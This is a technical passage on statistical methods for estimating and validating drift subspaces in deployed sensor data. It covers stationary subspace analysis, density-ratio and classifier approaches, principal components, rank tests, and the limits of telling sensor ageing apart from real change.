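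To find the stationary combinations, the analyst divides the record into $N$ blocks of equal length, which this literature calls epochs, and computes the mean $\mu_b$ and covariance $\Sigma_b$ of each. A shift and a whitening step then give the average block a mean of zero and a covariance of $I$. For a candidate matrix $B$ with orthonormal rows, the projected readings in block $b$ have mean $B\mu_b$ and covariance $B\Sigma_bB^\top$. SSA measures how far each block lies from the average by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and treats both as normal. The trace terms in the divergence add up to a constant because of the whitening, which leaves

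$$\min_{BB^\top = I}\ \sum_{b=1}^{N}\Big(-\log\det(B\Sigma_bB^\top) + \|B\mu_b\|^2\Big).$$

In the loose-connection example, SSA gives the doubling of variance the same score as a mean shift of 0.49 standard deviations with constant variance. With one block before the fault and one after, whitening turns the variances 1 and 2 into 2/3 and 4/3, so the score is $-\log(2/3) - \log(4/3) \approx 0.118$. A stationary combination scores zero.

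The rows of the best $B$ give the stationary combinations, and the directions orthogonal to them span the drift subspace in whitened coordinates. The analyst returns to the original coordinates by multiplying these directions by the square root of the average block covariance, as with whitened mean differences. Each block needs more readings than features, because otherwise $\Sigma_b$ is singular and the logarithm is undefined for some projections.

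### An eigenvalue problem instead of a search

The objective can have several local minima. *Algebraic Geometric Comparison of Probability Distributions* (Király, von Bünau and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three covariance matrices in two dimensions, where a gradient search on a related objective can converge to the wrong direction. Analysts can restart the search from several random points or use an approximation that needs no search. *Stationary Subspace Analysis Based on Second-Order Statistics* (Flumian, Matilainen and colleagues, 2021) describes and extends this analytic approximation.

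Let $E_b = \Sigma_b - I$ be the deviation of a block's covariance from the average. To second order,

$$-\log\det(I + BE_bB^\top) \approx -\mathrm{tr}(BE_bB^\top) + \tfrac12\mathrm{tr}\big((BE_bB^\top)^2\big).$$

The linear terms cancel when summed over the blocks, because the deviations average to zero. Replacing the quadratic term with $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(BE_b^2B^\top)$, which is never smaller, leaves an ordinary eigenvalue problem for

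$$M = \frac1N\sum_{b=1}^{N}\Big(\mu_b\mu_b^\top + \tfrac12(\Sigma_b - I)^2\Big).$$

Eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero give stationary combinations, and those with the largest eigenvalues give the drift directions in whitened coordinates. However, the square $E_b^2$ also contains any change in the covariance between a stationary source and a non-stationary one, so a stationary source can still get a positive eigenvalue. Flumian and colleagues rule this out by assuming that stationary and non-stationary sources are uncorrelated.

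The analytic version doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. Flumian and colleagues therefore compute separate matrices for changes in the mean, the variance and the autocorrelation, and look for one set of directions that makes all three as nearly diagonal as possible. They tested this on eight artificial series, three of them non-stationary, with 4,000 observations in six blocks. The component with changing variance scored 0.00 on means and 2.67 on variances, while the one with a shifting mean scored 0.53 on means and 0.03 on variances. The component with changing autocorrelation scored only 0.18 on the autocorrelation measure, so this kind of change is harder to detect. It could still matter in a sensor log, for example if an ageing sensor responds more slowly but its readings keep the same mean and variance.

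Real recordings can also change mainly in spread. Flumian and colleagues analysed a brain recording with 221,710 time points from 102 magnetic sensors and kept ten non-stationary components. In all ten, the variance score was higher than the mean score, and in four the mean score was 0.00.

The mean part of $M$ compares each block with the average of the whole record, so, like any analysis of levels, it can return a spurious leading component when the features follow random walks. A slowly wandering variance could produce a similar artefact in the variance part.

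A simulation by Blythe and colleagues in which only the covariance changes gives the clearest evidence of how much SSA can help. They generated 200 blocks of data from a mixture of stationary sources and two non-stationary ones. The means stayed at zero, and the variances of the two non-stationary sources switched between five states, with a 10% chance of a switch after each block. They tried to detect the switches by clustering blocks with similar means and covariances, and measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. Without SSA, the score approached 0.5 once there were 12 or more stationary sources. With SSA as a first step, the clusters were still informative about the switches when there were 30. The conditions were favourable because the data were normally distributed, the mixture was exactly linear and switches happened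 only at block boundaries.

### How many blocks are needed

Two blocks can be too few even if their covariances are known exactly. Suppose two features have covariance $I$ in the first block and variances of 2 and 0.5, still uncorrelated, in the second. Both features have changed, but the combination with weights $(1, \sqrt2)/\sqrt3$ has variance 1 in both blocks because the rise in one feature offsets the fall in the other. SSA would therefore classify that combination as stationary. Adding a third block with variances of 3 and 1 would correct this, since the combination's variance there is 1.67.

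Király and colleagues turn this into a general count. Each new block adds one linear equation, which says that the mean of a stationary combination has not moved, and one quadratic equation for its variance. If the changes are otherwise arbitrary, $k$ non-stationary directions can be identified from

$$N \ge \frac{k+1}{2} + 1$$

blocks, regardless of the number of features. Four changing directions need four blocks. When the means are constant, the linear equations are empty, and the same counting argument implies $N \ge k + 2$, or six blocks for four directions. (Király and colleagues do not state this second condition, but it follows from their result on the number of equations.)

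The directions are easier to estimate when a fault only adds independent noise. A combination then keeps its variance only if it gives no weight to that noise, so two blocks with exactly known covariances are enough to identify the directions for any $k$.

At the other extreme, even an unlimited number of blocks may not be enough if the changes always occur in the same proportions. *Stationary subspace analysis of nonstationary covariance processes*, by Sundararajan, Pipiras and Pourahmadi (2019), gives an example with three uncorrelated series whose variances are $2 + \sin(2\pi u)$, $3 - \sin(2\pi u)$ and $1 + \sin(2\pi u)$, where $u$ runs from 0 to 1 over the record. The sum of the first two series has a constant variance of 5, and the sum of the last two has a constant variance of 4. Each sum is stationary by itself, but their covariance is $3 - \sin(2\pi u)$, so they are not jointly stationary.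 The stationary subspace has dimension one, and either sum can serve as its basis. The two choices imply different drift subspaces, and there is no way to choose between them from the data. A sensor array in which all the variances follow the same daily temperature cycle might behave like this.

These counts assume exact covariances. When the covariances are estimated, cutting a record into more blocks adds equations but makes each one noisier. Flumian and colleagues compared 2, 6 and 12 blocks in 2,000 simulated datasets for each setting. Two blocks always gave the worst results, and six did better than twelve for shorter records. They also recommend blocks of unequal length, because equal blocks that match a seasonal cycle can hide it completely.

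Király and colleagues also propose an algorithm that avoids local minima by solving the equations directly with Gaussian elimination. In its basic form, it needs many more blocks than identification does. For two drift directions among 128 features, it needs 256 blocks, which makes it impractical for most deployment logs.

### Two samples and their density ratio

SSA can only find changes in the mean and covariance. Suppose a sensor's readings are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, but after a fault they are either $-1$ or $+1$, each half the time. The mean and variance are unchanged, so SSA gives this change a score of zero.

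Methods based on the density ratio have no such restriction. They use a sample of old readings and a sample of new ones to estimate $r(x) = q_1(x)/q_0(x)$, the ratio of the new probability density to the old at $x$. If only a few directions have changed and the rest of the distribution is independent of them, $r$ depends only on a few linear combinations of the coordinates of $x$.

Sugiyama and colleagues built on this idea in 2011 with least-squares hetero-distributional subspace search (LHSS), which looks for the subspace in which the two samples differ most. One can fit a function $g$ to the unknown ratio by minimising

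$$\mathbb{E}_{q_0}[g(x)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{q_1}[g(x)],$$

which differs from the mean squared error $\mathbb{E}_{q_0}[(r - g)^2]$ only by a constant. Both expectations are averages over samples, so there is no need to estimate either density. If $g$ may use only the projection of $x$ onto a candidate subspace, the lowest achievable loss is $-\mathbb{E}_{q_0}[r_W^2]$, where $r_W$ is the density ratio of the projected data. Projection can discard differences but cannot create them, so this loss is lowest when the subspace contains every combination on which $r$ depends. LHSS alternates between fitting the ratio and adjusting the subspace to reduce the loss.

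The wider distribution should be $q_0$, the denominator of the density ratio, even if it is the newer one. For the loose connection, the ratio of new density to old is $e^{x^2/4}/\sqrt2$. Its mean square over the old readings is infinite, so the squared loss is useless. The ratio of old to new never exceeds $\sqrt2$, so its mean square is finite.

LHSS fails when the ratio does not fit into a small subspace. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation*, avoid this assumption by building the ratio as a product of functions that each depend on one direction:

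$$r(x) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{J} f_j(a_j^\top x).$$

The algorithm starts from a ratio of 1 everywhere. At each step, it looks for the direction $a_j$ and the curve $f_j$ that most reduce the squared loss, then multiplies the current ratio by the new factor. It repeats this until the loss on validation data stops falling. Each curve is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions. If the direction and the positions of these functions are fixed, the best weights have a closed-form solution. A gradient method adjusts the direction.

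Wang and colleagues compared the result with LHSS and other estimators. One test used pairs of correlated and uncorrelated ten-dimensional normal vectors, and the task was to estimate their mutual information from 5,000 pairs. With a correlation of 0.8, the true value is about 5.1. Projection pursuit had an average error of 0.27, a classifier 2.58 and LHSS 4.08. This test violates the assumption behind LHSS because all 20 dimensions matter.

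Wang and colleagues ran another test, which suits LHSS much better. They created covariate shift in five regression datasets by selecting training cases along one random direction, then reweighted those cases using the estimated ratio. On a dataset of diamond prices, the normalised squared error was 0.231 without weights, 0.220 with LHSS and 0.133 with projection pursuit. Projection pursuit had the lowest error on four of the five datasets and was close to the best on the fifth.

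These experiments measure the quality of the ratio, not how well the method recovers the drift subspace. Wang and colleagues prove that each estimated direction approaches the best choice for its step as the samples grow. But each step depends on the ones before it, so the directions need not be orthogonal, and there may be more of them than dimensions of drift. An engineer who wants a basis would still have to reduce them to a common subspace.

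### A classifier that separates old data from new

Another method is to train a classifier to distinguish old readings from new ones. With equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier's score, before conversion to a probability, is the logarithm of the density ratio. If the classifier is linear, its weights directly give a direction. A linear classifier can detect shifts in the mean, but it cannot detect the loose connection, because that change is symmetrical and the best weight on the sensor is therefore zero.

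A nonlinear classifier can learn the change, and the gradient of its score then shows which features matter at each reading. For the loose connection, the ideal score is $x^2/4$ plus a constant, and its gradient is $x/2$. The gradients again average to zero because those at positive and negative readings cancel, but the squared gradients average 0.5.

For several features, the equivalent of squaring is to average the outer product of the gradient with itself:

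$$H = \mathbb{E}_{q_1}\big[\nabla\log r(x)\,\nabla\log r(x)^\top\big].$$

The matrix's top eigenvectors are the directions along which the two distributions differ most. Baptista, Brennan and Marzouk (2024), in *Dimension reduction via score ratio matching*, use this matrix in Bayesian inference to find the few combinations of parameters that the data help determine. In their work, $q_1$ is the distribution of the parameters given the data, and $q_0$ is a standard normal reference. The mathematics also applies to drift if the whitened old readings are close to normal, although they do not test that use.

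Their theory shows that if we describe the new distribution as the reference altered only along the top $k$ eigenvectors, the best such description has a Kullback-Leibler error of at most half the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. The loose connection has an eigenvalue of 0.5, so discarding its direction adds at most 0.25 to the error, and the exact amount is 0.15. A mean shift of half a standard deviation has an eigenvalue of 0.25. When the gradient is only an estimate, the bound is looser and also includes the estimate's mean squared error. This is a concern with classifiers, because a network can separate the samples well and still have erratic gradients. Baptista and colleagues instead fit the gradient of the log ratio directly.

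Directions from a density ratio or a classifier need to be converted before they can define a penalty. After a pure mean shift, the gradient of the log ratio gives Fisher's discriminant rather than the direction of movement. Whitening the readings first and transforming the directions back, as with mean differences, recovers the direction of movement. This also works when independent noise appears along one direction.

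If neighbouring readings are similar and the engineer assigns them at random to training and test sets, a classifier can appear accurate simply because the test readings are almost the same as the training ones. Keeping whole stretches of time out of training avoids this. An input such as a battery voltage may also fall so steadily that it separates the samples perfectly. The classifier then learns little about the other changes, and its gradients mostly reflect the battery voltage. Wang and colleagues describe a related difficulty for density ratios in general. When two distributions are far apart, hardly any readings fall in the region between them, so the ratio there is poorly determined.

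### Why the top principal components can miss the drift

Drift may lie along directions in which the readings ordinarily vary little, so reducing a large set of features to its top principal components before looking for drift could miss it.

Suppose two standardised sensors have a correlation of 0.9. The top component is proportional to their sum and has a variance of 1.9, or 95% of the total. The minor component is proportional to their difference and has a variance of 0.1. Adding independent noise with variance 1 to one sensor raises the variance along the top component by about a quarter, from 1.9 to 2.4, and the variance along the minor component sixfold, from 0.1 to 0.6. An engineer who had kept only the top component would see only the smaller of these relative increases. Any drift direction estimated from that component would also have to be the sum of the sensors, which is 45° from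 the true direction, the noisy sensor's axis.

Kuncheva and Faithfull asked in 2014 which principal components react most to a change in the data. Tveten (2019) recounts in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* that they used a short two-dimensional argument to recommend monitoring those with the least variance. Tveten objects that they considered changes in the components themselves. If every component's variance rises by the same amount, the smallest variance obviously grows most in proportion, but this does not show which changes in the original features would have that effect.

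Tveten therefore starts from changes in the features. He measures each component's sensitivity to a change by the Hellinger distance between its distributions before and after the change. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For two positively correlated features, the minor component is more sensitive to a shift in one mean, to equal shifts of the two means in opposite directions, to an increase in one variance and to most changes in the correlation.

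The top component is more sensitive than the minor one when both means shift equally in the same direction, because the shift changes the sum of the variables but not their difference. It is usually also more sensitive when one variance falls. The minor component is more sensitive to such a fall only if the correlation is above about 0.87 and the fall is large. At a correlation of 0.9, for example, the standard deviation has to drop by more than half. If both standard deviations change by the same factor, the components are equally sensitive.

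For higher dimensions, Tveten simulated 1,000 random correlation matrices, with 1,000 sets of changes for each. With both 20 and 100 features, the minor components were the most sensitive on average to changes in means, variances and correlations. But the results varied widely from case to case, and the averages depend on which changes one considers typical. In a sensor array, for example, a change in humidity or supply voltage may move all the readings together, and the top component is the most sensitive to that kind of change.

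A component can also be more sensitive to drift without moving further than the others. If one of the two sensors shifts by 0.5, both components move by 0.35. This is 1.1 standard deviations for the minor component but only 0.26 for the top one, so the minor component shows the shift much more clearly. A penalty has to cover both, because half of the drift energy lies along each. It is therefore safer to look for drift in all the features and reduce the dimension afterwards. If there are too few readings for that, the engineer can at least check the discarded components for changes in mean and variance.

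The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Changes it can find | Data needed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-mean differences | Shifts in the mean | Two or more blocks | One singular value decomposition |
| Difference of two covariance matrices | Changes in variance and correlation | Two blocks with many more readings than features | One eigendecomposition |
| SSA by search | Changes in mean and covariance | Several blocks, each with more readings than features | Repeated searches from different starting points |
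| Analytic SSA | The same, if stationary and non-stationary sources are uncorrelated | Several blocks, long enough for stable covariances | One eigendecomposition |
| LHSS | Any change confined to a small subspace | Two overlapping samples | A new ratio fit at each step of the subspace search |
| Projection-pursuit density ratio | Changes in any feature of the distribution | Two overlapping samples; 5,000 readings each in the simulated tests | A search for each direction, plus validation |
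| Linear classifier | Mainly shifts in the mean | Two samples and held-out stretches of time | Low |
| Nonlinear classifier with gradients | Any change the classifier can learn | Large overlapping samples and held-out stretches of time | Training a network, then one eigendecomposition |
| Monitoring minor principal components | Isolated mean shifts, variance increases and most correlation changes; weak on shifts common to all features | Old data for the components, new data for comparison | One eigendecomposition |

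## Choosing the rank and testing whether the subspace is real

A singular value decomposition returns orthonormal directions for any matrix, including one that contains only noise. An engineer who has computed a basis still has to decide how many columns to keep, and whether any of them describes real movement. (Derivations and numbers below that name no source do not come from the literature, and the numbers are invented.)

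### The number of blocks limits the rank

A record of $m+1$ blocks has $m$ differences between neighbouring means, so the matrix $D$ has $m$ rows and its rank is at most $m$. Comparing blocks that are further apart does not raise this limit, because the difference between the fifth block and the second is the sum of the three steps between them. Nor does subtracting the noise term, which leaves at most $m$ positive eigenvalues. Covariance methods do not have this limit, because the difference between two covariance matrices can have full rank.

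If a search selects the largest available rank, the true rank is therefore still unknown. In Landers's gas-sensor study, validation kept all four available directions. The true number might be four or ten, or it might be one, with the other three directions being noise that happened not to worsen the validation results. Cutting the same record into shorter blocks would allow higher ranks but make each block's mean noisier.

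Captured energy cannot determine the rank or show that the subspace is real, because the full set of directions always captures 100% of the differences that produced it. The shares of the leading directions can also mislead. Suppose five blocks contain no drift, only independent noise in many features. Each middle block's mean appears in two neighbouring differences with opposite signs, so neighbouring differences have a correlation of $-1/2$. The inner products of the four differences then form, approximately, a multiple of the matrix with 2 on the diagonal and $-1$ next to it, whose eigenvalues are 3.62, 2.62, 1.38 and 0.38. The four directions therefore account for about 45%, 33%, 17% and 5% of the energy, which on a plot looks like a dominant drift direction followed by a tail.

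### Why the gap between eigenvalues matters

Let $M$ be the matrix whose top $k$ eigenvectors the engineer wants, such as the true average of $\delta\delta^\top$ over the steps, and let $\hat M$ be its estimate. The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 limits how far the eigenvectors of $\hat M$ can be from those of $M$. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that is easier to apply. For the top $k$ eigenvectors it is

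$$\|\sin\Theta(\hat V, V)\|_F \le \frac{2\min\big(\sqrt{k}\,\|\hat M - M\|_{\mathrm{op}},\ \|\hat M - M\|_F\big)}{\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}}.$$

The left-hand side is the square root of the summed squared sines of the principal angles. The operator norm $\|\cdot\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the most a matrix can stretch a unit vector, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The denominator is the gap between the last eigenvalue the engineer keeps and the next one. Statisticians usually quote a version whose denominator mixes true and estimated eigenvalues, so they first have to show that the estimated ones are well separated. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives the simpler bound $\sin\theta_{\max} \le 2\|\hat M - M\|_{\mathrm{op}}/(\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1})$ for the largest angle alone.

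The proof starts from the eigenvalue equation of $M$. Because $\hat M$ is close to $M$, the eigenvectors of $\hat M$ nearly satisfy this equation, with a remainder of at most $2\sqrt{k}\,\|\hat M - M\|_{\mathrm{op}}$. Any part of $\hat V$ outside the true subspace contributes at least its length times the gap to the remainder, so its length is at most the remainder divided by the gap.

The bound does not depend on the gaps between the eigenvalues that the engineer keeps. Suppose $M$ is diagonal with eigenvalues 1.02, 1.00 and 0.10, and every off-diagonal entry of $\hat M$ is too large by 0.03. The estimated top eigenvector is then 36° from the true one, but the plane spanned by the top two estimated eigenvectors is only 2.6° off. The error has operator norm 0.06 and the gap for the plane is 0.90, so the bound on the sine is $0.12/0.90 = 0.13$, or 7.7°. For the top eigenvector alone, the gap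 is 0.02 and the bound is 6, which is useless because a sine never exceeds 1.

$k$ should therefore fall at a large gap, here after the second eigenvalue. A drift-aligned penalty depends only on the span of $V$, so rotating the two vectors within their plane does not affect it. If we kept only one vector, the estimate would capture 47.7% of the energy, close to the 48.1% captured by the true top eigenvector. But another sample could easily give a quite different vector, and an engineer comparing the two might conclude that the drift had changed direction. *The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026), a paper on penalties that target expected shifts, makes the same point about identifiability and gives the image dataset Office-31 as a case without a usable gap.

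The bound is hard to use in practice because the true gap is unknown. Each estimated eigenvalue can be off by as much as $\|\hat M - M\|_{\mathrm{op}}$, so the estimated gap can be off by twice that. Yu and colleagues construct a case with true eigenvalues of 3 and 1 in which an error just over half the gap makes the estimated subspace orthogonal to the true one. The theorem also only bounds the distance from the eigenvectors of $M$, which may be unrelated to drift if the engineer has not corrected for noise.

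### Shuffling the record

One can see what singular values look like without drift by destroying the drift and recomputing them. Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965 for choosing the number of principal components, works similarly. In the version described in *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017), the analyst shuffles the values of each feature separately and computes the singular values, and does this 19 times by default. The top component counts as real if its singular value exceeds the top singular value from all 19 shuffles, which would happen by chance one time in 20. The analyst then tests the next component in the same way and stops at the first failure.

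*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses a permutation test of this kind on AI benchmark scores. The second component had an eigenvalue of 1.49, so an older rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, would have kept it. The permutation test rejected it because the 95th percentile for the scrambled data was 1.92. The paper could not apply the test to a subset of four models and four benchmarks.

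Scrambling each feature separately also destroys the correlations between features, but sensor readings are correlated whether or not they drift. For a drift test, the engineer should keep each reading intact and break only its connection with time:

1. Compute the singular values of $D$ from the real record.
2. Cut the record into chunks of consecutive readings, several to a block.
3. Assign the chunks to blocks at random, with the readings inside each chunk in their original order.
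4. Recompute the block means, the differences and the singular values, including any whitening or noise correction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times.
6. Compare the largest real singular value with the 95th percentile of the largest shuffled ones. If it is higher, compare the second-largest values, and so on until one fails.

Shuffling whole chunks preserves short-range dependence, which prevents false alarms. Suppose readings are hourly and have a correlation of $0.9^k$ at a lag of $k$ hours. Shuffling individual readings would make the noise singular values less than a quarter of their true size, and ordinary noise would look like strong drift. One-day chunks make these values about 20% too small, and one-week chunks make them a few per cent too small. However, a two-week block contains only two one-week chunks, so longer blocks may be necessary.

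Smaller drift directions are harder to find this way. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that parallel analysis reliably selects large components in certain high-dimensional models but misses smaller ones. In the drift test, shuffling the chunks turns a large drift into extra noise in every block, which raises the threshold for the other directions. For instance, a steady rise of ten standard deviations increases the variance along its direction from 1 to 9.3. Subtracting each block's mean before shuffling prevents this but also removes some of the noise, which the engineer can restore by multiplying the deviations by $\sqrt{c/(c-1)}$, where $c$ is the number of chunks per block.

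A singular value that passes the test shows that the block means moved more than chance would explain. The cause could be ageing, but it could also be the season, a different mixture of gases or a run of missing night-time readings. Independent random walks would pass too, even though their past direction doesn't predict their next step.

### Splitting the blocks in half

A split-half test measures how reproducible the basis is. The engineer divides the days of each block alternately between two sets, A and B, estimates a basis from each set, and computes the principal angles between the two bases. The engineer can also measure how much of the movement in B the basis from A captures. If readings on neighbouring days are correlated, leaving a gap between the two sets makes them closer to independent.

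The angle between the halves is larger than the error of the full estimate, because each half has fewer readings and both have errors. In the earlier example with 128 independent features and 8,000 readings per block, the full estimate was about 20° off. Estimates from half the readings are 27° off, and since their errors are nearly orthogonal, they differ from each other by 37°. For a single direction and noise that is equal in all directions, one can work backwards from the angle $\varphi$ between the halves to the error $\theta$ of the full estimate:

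$$\tan^2\theta \approx \tfrac12\Big(\frac{1}{\cos\varphi} - 1\Big).$$

Agreement between the halves does not show that the direction is right. When features are correlated, both halves may return the direction of greatest ordinary variance. A better use of the split is to multiply the differences from one half by those from the other. Since the errors in the two halves are independent and average to zero,

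$$\mathbb{E}[d_A d_B^\top] = \delta\delta^\top,$$

and the noise term disappears without any estimate of $\Sigma$. The engineer can average these products over the differences, make the matrix symmetric and take its top eigenvectors. This removes the bias, but at the cost of more random error. In the earlier correlated example, with 20 blocks of 500 readings, the noise along the direction of greatest variance has a standard deviation of about 0.09, compared with 0.06 after subtraction, and the signal is only 0.04.

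### Bootstrapping the angle

To bootstrap an interval for the angle, the engineer draws $m$ differences from the original $m$ with replacement, recomputes the basis, and records its largest principal angle to the original basis. After 1,000 repetitions, the 95th percentile of these angles serves as an upper limit. Neighbouring differences share a block mean, so drawing runs of several consecutive differences is safer.

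Resampling the differences is unreliable when there are few of them. If a rank-four basis comes from four differences, only 9% of the resamples contain all four, and the rest cannot produce a basis of that rank. Every resampled basis also lies in the span of the original differences, so the interval leaves out any error in that span. With only one difference, every resample returns the same direction and the angle is always 0°, although the earlier example with 80 readings per block had an error of 74°.

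Resampling chunks of readings within each block, while keeping the blocks in order, produces directions outside the span, but it still understates the error when there are many features. The original difference already contains the noise of the real record, and the bootstrap measures only the effect of adding more noise to it. In the 80-reading example, the typical bootstrap angle would be about 44°, well below the true 74°. I would therefore not trust a narrow bootstrap interval for 128 features unless the split-half angle were also small.

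### Random subspaces as a control

An estimated basis should capture more of the movement than a random one. To draw a random basis $V$, the engineer fills a $p \times k$ matrix with independent standard normal numbers and makes the columns orthonormal. All directions are equally likely, so the average of $VV^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Since its trace is $k$, that multiple is $k/p$, and a random subspace captures on average a fraction $k/p$ of any movement. For four directions among 128 features, that is 3.1%.

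In the Tetouan data, which have 13 inputs, two random directions should capture about 15% of the movement on average. Landers drew one random plane, which captured 17.7% of the movement during deployment, while a basis from the earlier months captured 92.5%. One draw is a weak control because results vary widely between draws. If all the movement were along a single direction, one random plane in 20 would capture more than 42% of it. Still, fewer than one in a million would capture 92.5%, so that result is very unlikely to be chance. However, eight of the 13 inputs are calendar features, and any that follow the time of year move predictably even if the weather doesn't change.

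The comparison with random subspaces is fair only on differences that were not used in the estimate. In the five-block example without drift, the top two directions capture 78% of the energy in the data used to estimate them, while two random directions among 128 capture 1.6%. Even on later data, a wrong basis can capture much of the energy if the features are correlated. A direction with 40 of the 128 units of ordinary variance captures 31% of the noise in any later difference, compared with 0.8% for a random direction. The top $k$ principal components of the within-block covariance are therefore a more demanding control than random subspaces.

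### Tests for the number of non-stationary directions

Stationary subspace analysis has its own tests for the rank. Earlier work used a sequence of likelihood-ratio tests that assume normal data. Sundararajan and colleagues replace these with tests based on the eigenvalues of $C(u)$, the covariance at time $u$ minus the average covariance over the record. A combination of features with weights $w$ keeps its variance if $w^\top C(u)w = 0$. Zero eigenvalues give such combinations directly, and a positive eigenvalue can cancel a negative one. With $z$ zero, $a$ positive and $b$ negative eigenvalues, the number of stationary directions at time $u$ is therefore

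$$z + \min(a, b).$$

In the earlier two-block example, one variance rose and the other fell, so $C(u)$ had one positive and one negative eigenvalue, and one combination appeared stationary.

The test for $z$ starts with $r = p$ and the hypothesis that the $r$ smallest squared eigenvalues are all zero. The analyst standardises the matrix, adds up these squared eigenvalues, and scales the sum by the amount of data near time $u$. If the hypothesis is true, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $r(r+1)/2$ degrees of freedom. If the result is too large for that distribution, the analyst reduces $r$ by one and tests again. A second version averages the statistic over a whole period and compares it with a normal distribution.

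Sundararajan and colleagues simulated four models with three or four features and records of 200 to 2,000 observations, repeating each simulation 100 times. The estimates improved with longer records and were better than those of an earlier frequency-based method. A log with 128 features is a much harder problem, and the theory assumes that the number of features stays fixed as the record grows. It also assumes independent observations with a mean of zero, so it does not count shifts in the mean, and it assumes that the same combinations remain stationary throughout, which no test can yet check. Because the procedure starts by assuming that nothing has changed, too little data tends to make it stop early and report too few drift directions.

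*Stationary Subspace Analysis for Spatial Data* (Saarela, Pere and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of non-stationary directions by adding artificial features that do not drift. The method whitens the data, appends $r$ columns of white noise, and computes the eigenvectors of a matrix that measures differences between blocks, like the matrix $M$ of analytic SSA. An eigenvector that describes real non-stationarity should give almost no weight to the artificial columns. The other eigenvectors have eigenvalues near zero and can mix real and artificial columns freely.

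Let $f(i)$ be the squared weight that the $i$-th eigenvector gives to the artificial columns, averaged over ten or so draws of the noise. Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ be the eigenvalues without the artificial columns, in decreasing order. The estimated rank is the value of $k$ that minimises

$$g(k) = \frac{\lambda_{k+1}}{\lambda_1 + \cdots + \lambda_{k+1}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} f(i).$$

The fraction is large while important directions are still missing, and the sum grows once $k$ includes directions that are only noise. With eigenvalues of 3, 1, 0.05 and 0.04 and artificial weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.5 for the first three eigenvectors, $g$ is 1, 0.26, 0.05 and 0.55 at $k=0$, 1, 2 and 3. It is smallest at $k=2$, so the estimated rank is two. The ladle estimator, an older method, uses the same kind of sum but measures how much the eigenvectors vary across bootstrap samples.

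Saarela and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps with 3,600 locations and eight features. Three hidden components were non-stationary, one each in mean, variance and spatial dependence. They divided the map into 16 squares and ran 2,000 repetitions for each of four values of $r$. With one artificial column, most versions found too many components, and with more columns they began to find too few. A version that combines all three kinds of change did best with five or ten columns. The version that uses only means typically found one component, so a low estimate may only reflect the choice of matrix. On real measurements of 36 chemical elements in moss, the combined version found five non-stationary directions among 35.

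Saarela and colleagues say the method should transfer to time series with little change, but their simulations are all spatial. The method also assumes at least one non-stationary direction. At $k=0$ the fraction is always 1, even if every eigenvalue is tiny, so the method can't be used to decide whether there is any drift. The shuffling test can be used to check that first.

### A real direction need not be a harmful one

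These tests use only the inputs, so they can't show whether the drift affects the model. In the earlier toy classifier, every test could detect a large drift in $x_2$ that barely changes the output, while a harmful drift in $x_1$ might be too small to detect.

The tests also cannot show that a direction is safe to penalise. Rajput assumes that the input moves without changing its label and gives no general way to check this from data. Under that assumption, he proves for a linear model that no penalty, however strong, removes the sensitivity along a direction that the basis misses completely. This is a reason to include a doubtful direction, but only if it carries no information about the target.

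## Separating nuisance drift from changes that carry information

A drift direction can be real, stable and precisely estimated, and the unlabelled readings may still not show whether the sensors have aged or the target itself has moved. A made-up example with two sensors shows why. (Other numbers and derivations in this section that name no source are also made up for illustration.)

Suppose an engineer wants to predict the concentration of a gas, which has mean 0 and variance 1 during training. Sensor A reads it exactly, and sensor B reads it with an independent error of variance 0.25. After a year of deployment, sensor A's average reading has risen by 2, sensor B's is the same, and nothing else about the readings has changed. This could be because sensor A has aged and now reads 2 too high, or because the concentration has risen by 2 and sensor B has aged and now reads 2 too low.

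Both explanations imply the same labelled training data and the same unlabelled readings afterwards, so any estimator that uses only these data must give the same answer in both cases. This applies to covariance methods and density ratios, and a longer record does not change it.

The right decision depends on which explanation is true. A model that relies on sensor A has a mean squared error of 4 if sensor A has aged, and zero if the concentration has risen. A strong drift-aligned penalty would make the model rely on sensor B instead of sensor A. Its error would then be 0.2 if sensor A has aged, but 4.2 if the concentration has risen.

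Most engineers would blame sensor A, because otherwise the measured quantity must really have risen while sensor B aged by exactly the amount needed to hide the rise. That judgement is reasonable, but it is based on experience of how sensors fail, not on the readings.

For a single continuous reading, some increasing function always turns the old distribution into the new one, so ageing that distorts every reading in that way can always explain the change. A change in the cases arriving can always explain it too, if labels still depend on the readings as before. Chen, Zaharia and Zou point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) that a joint change in features and labels is not identifiable without new labels. For changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ alone, which unlabelled readings cannot reveal, *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under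 Concept Drifts* proposes preparing for the worst case. An ageing array's inputs visibly move, so it's easy to forget that the meaning of the movement is still unknown.

Some methods try to separate nuisance drift from informative changes without labels. *Veli* (2025), an unsupervised correction method for low-cost air-quality sensors, tries to separate the true pollutant reading from sensor noise. Its benchmark contains readings from 23,737 low-cost sensors and reference stations. Such a method may work well, but it has to rely on something besides the readings it corrects, such as an assumption about how sensor errors behave.

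### When only the class mix changes

A classifier can face this problem even if no sensor ages. Suppose two classes are equally common and have mean readings $m$ and $-m$, so the overall mean is zero. If the share of the class at $m$ rises from 50% to 70%, the overall mean becomes

$$0.7m - 0.3m = 0.4m.$$

In general, a change of $\Delta p$ in the share moves the mean by $2\,\Delta p\,m$. The distribution within each class is unchanged, but a drift estimator based on block means returns the direction of $m$, which is the direction the classifier needs to tell the classes apart.

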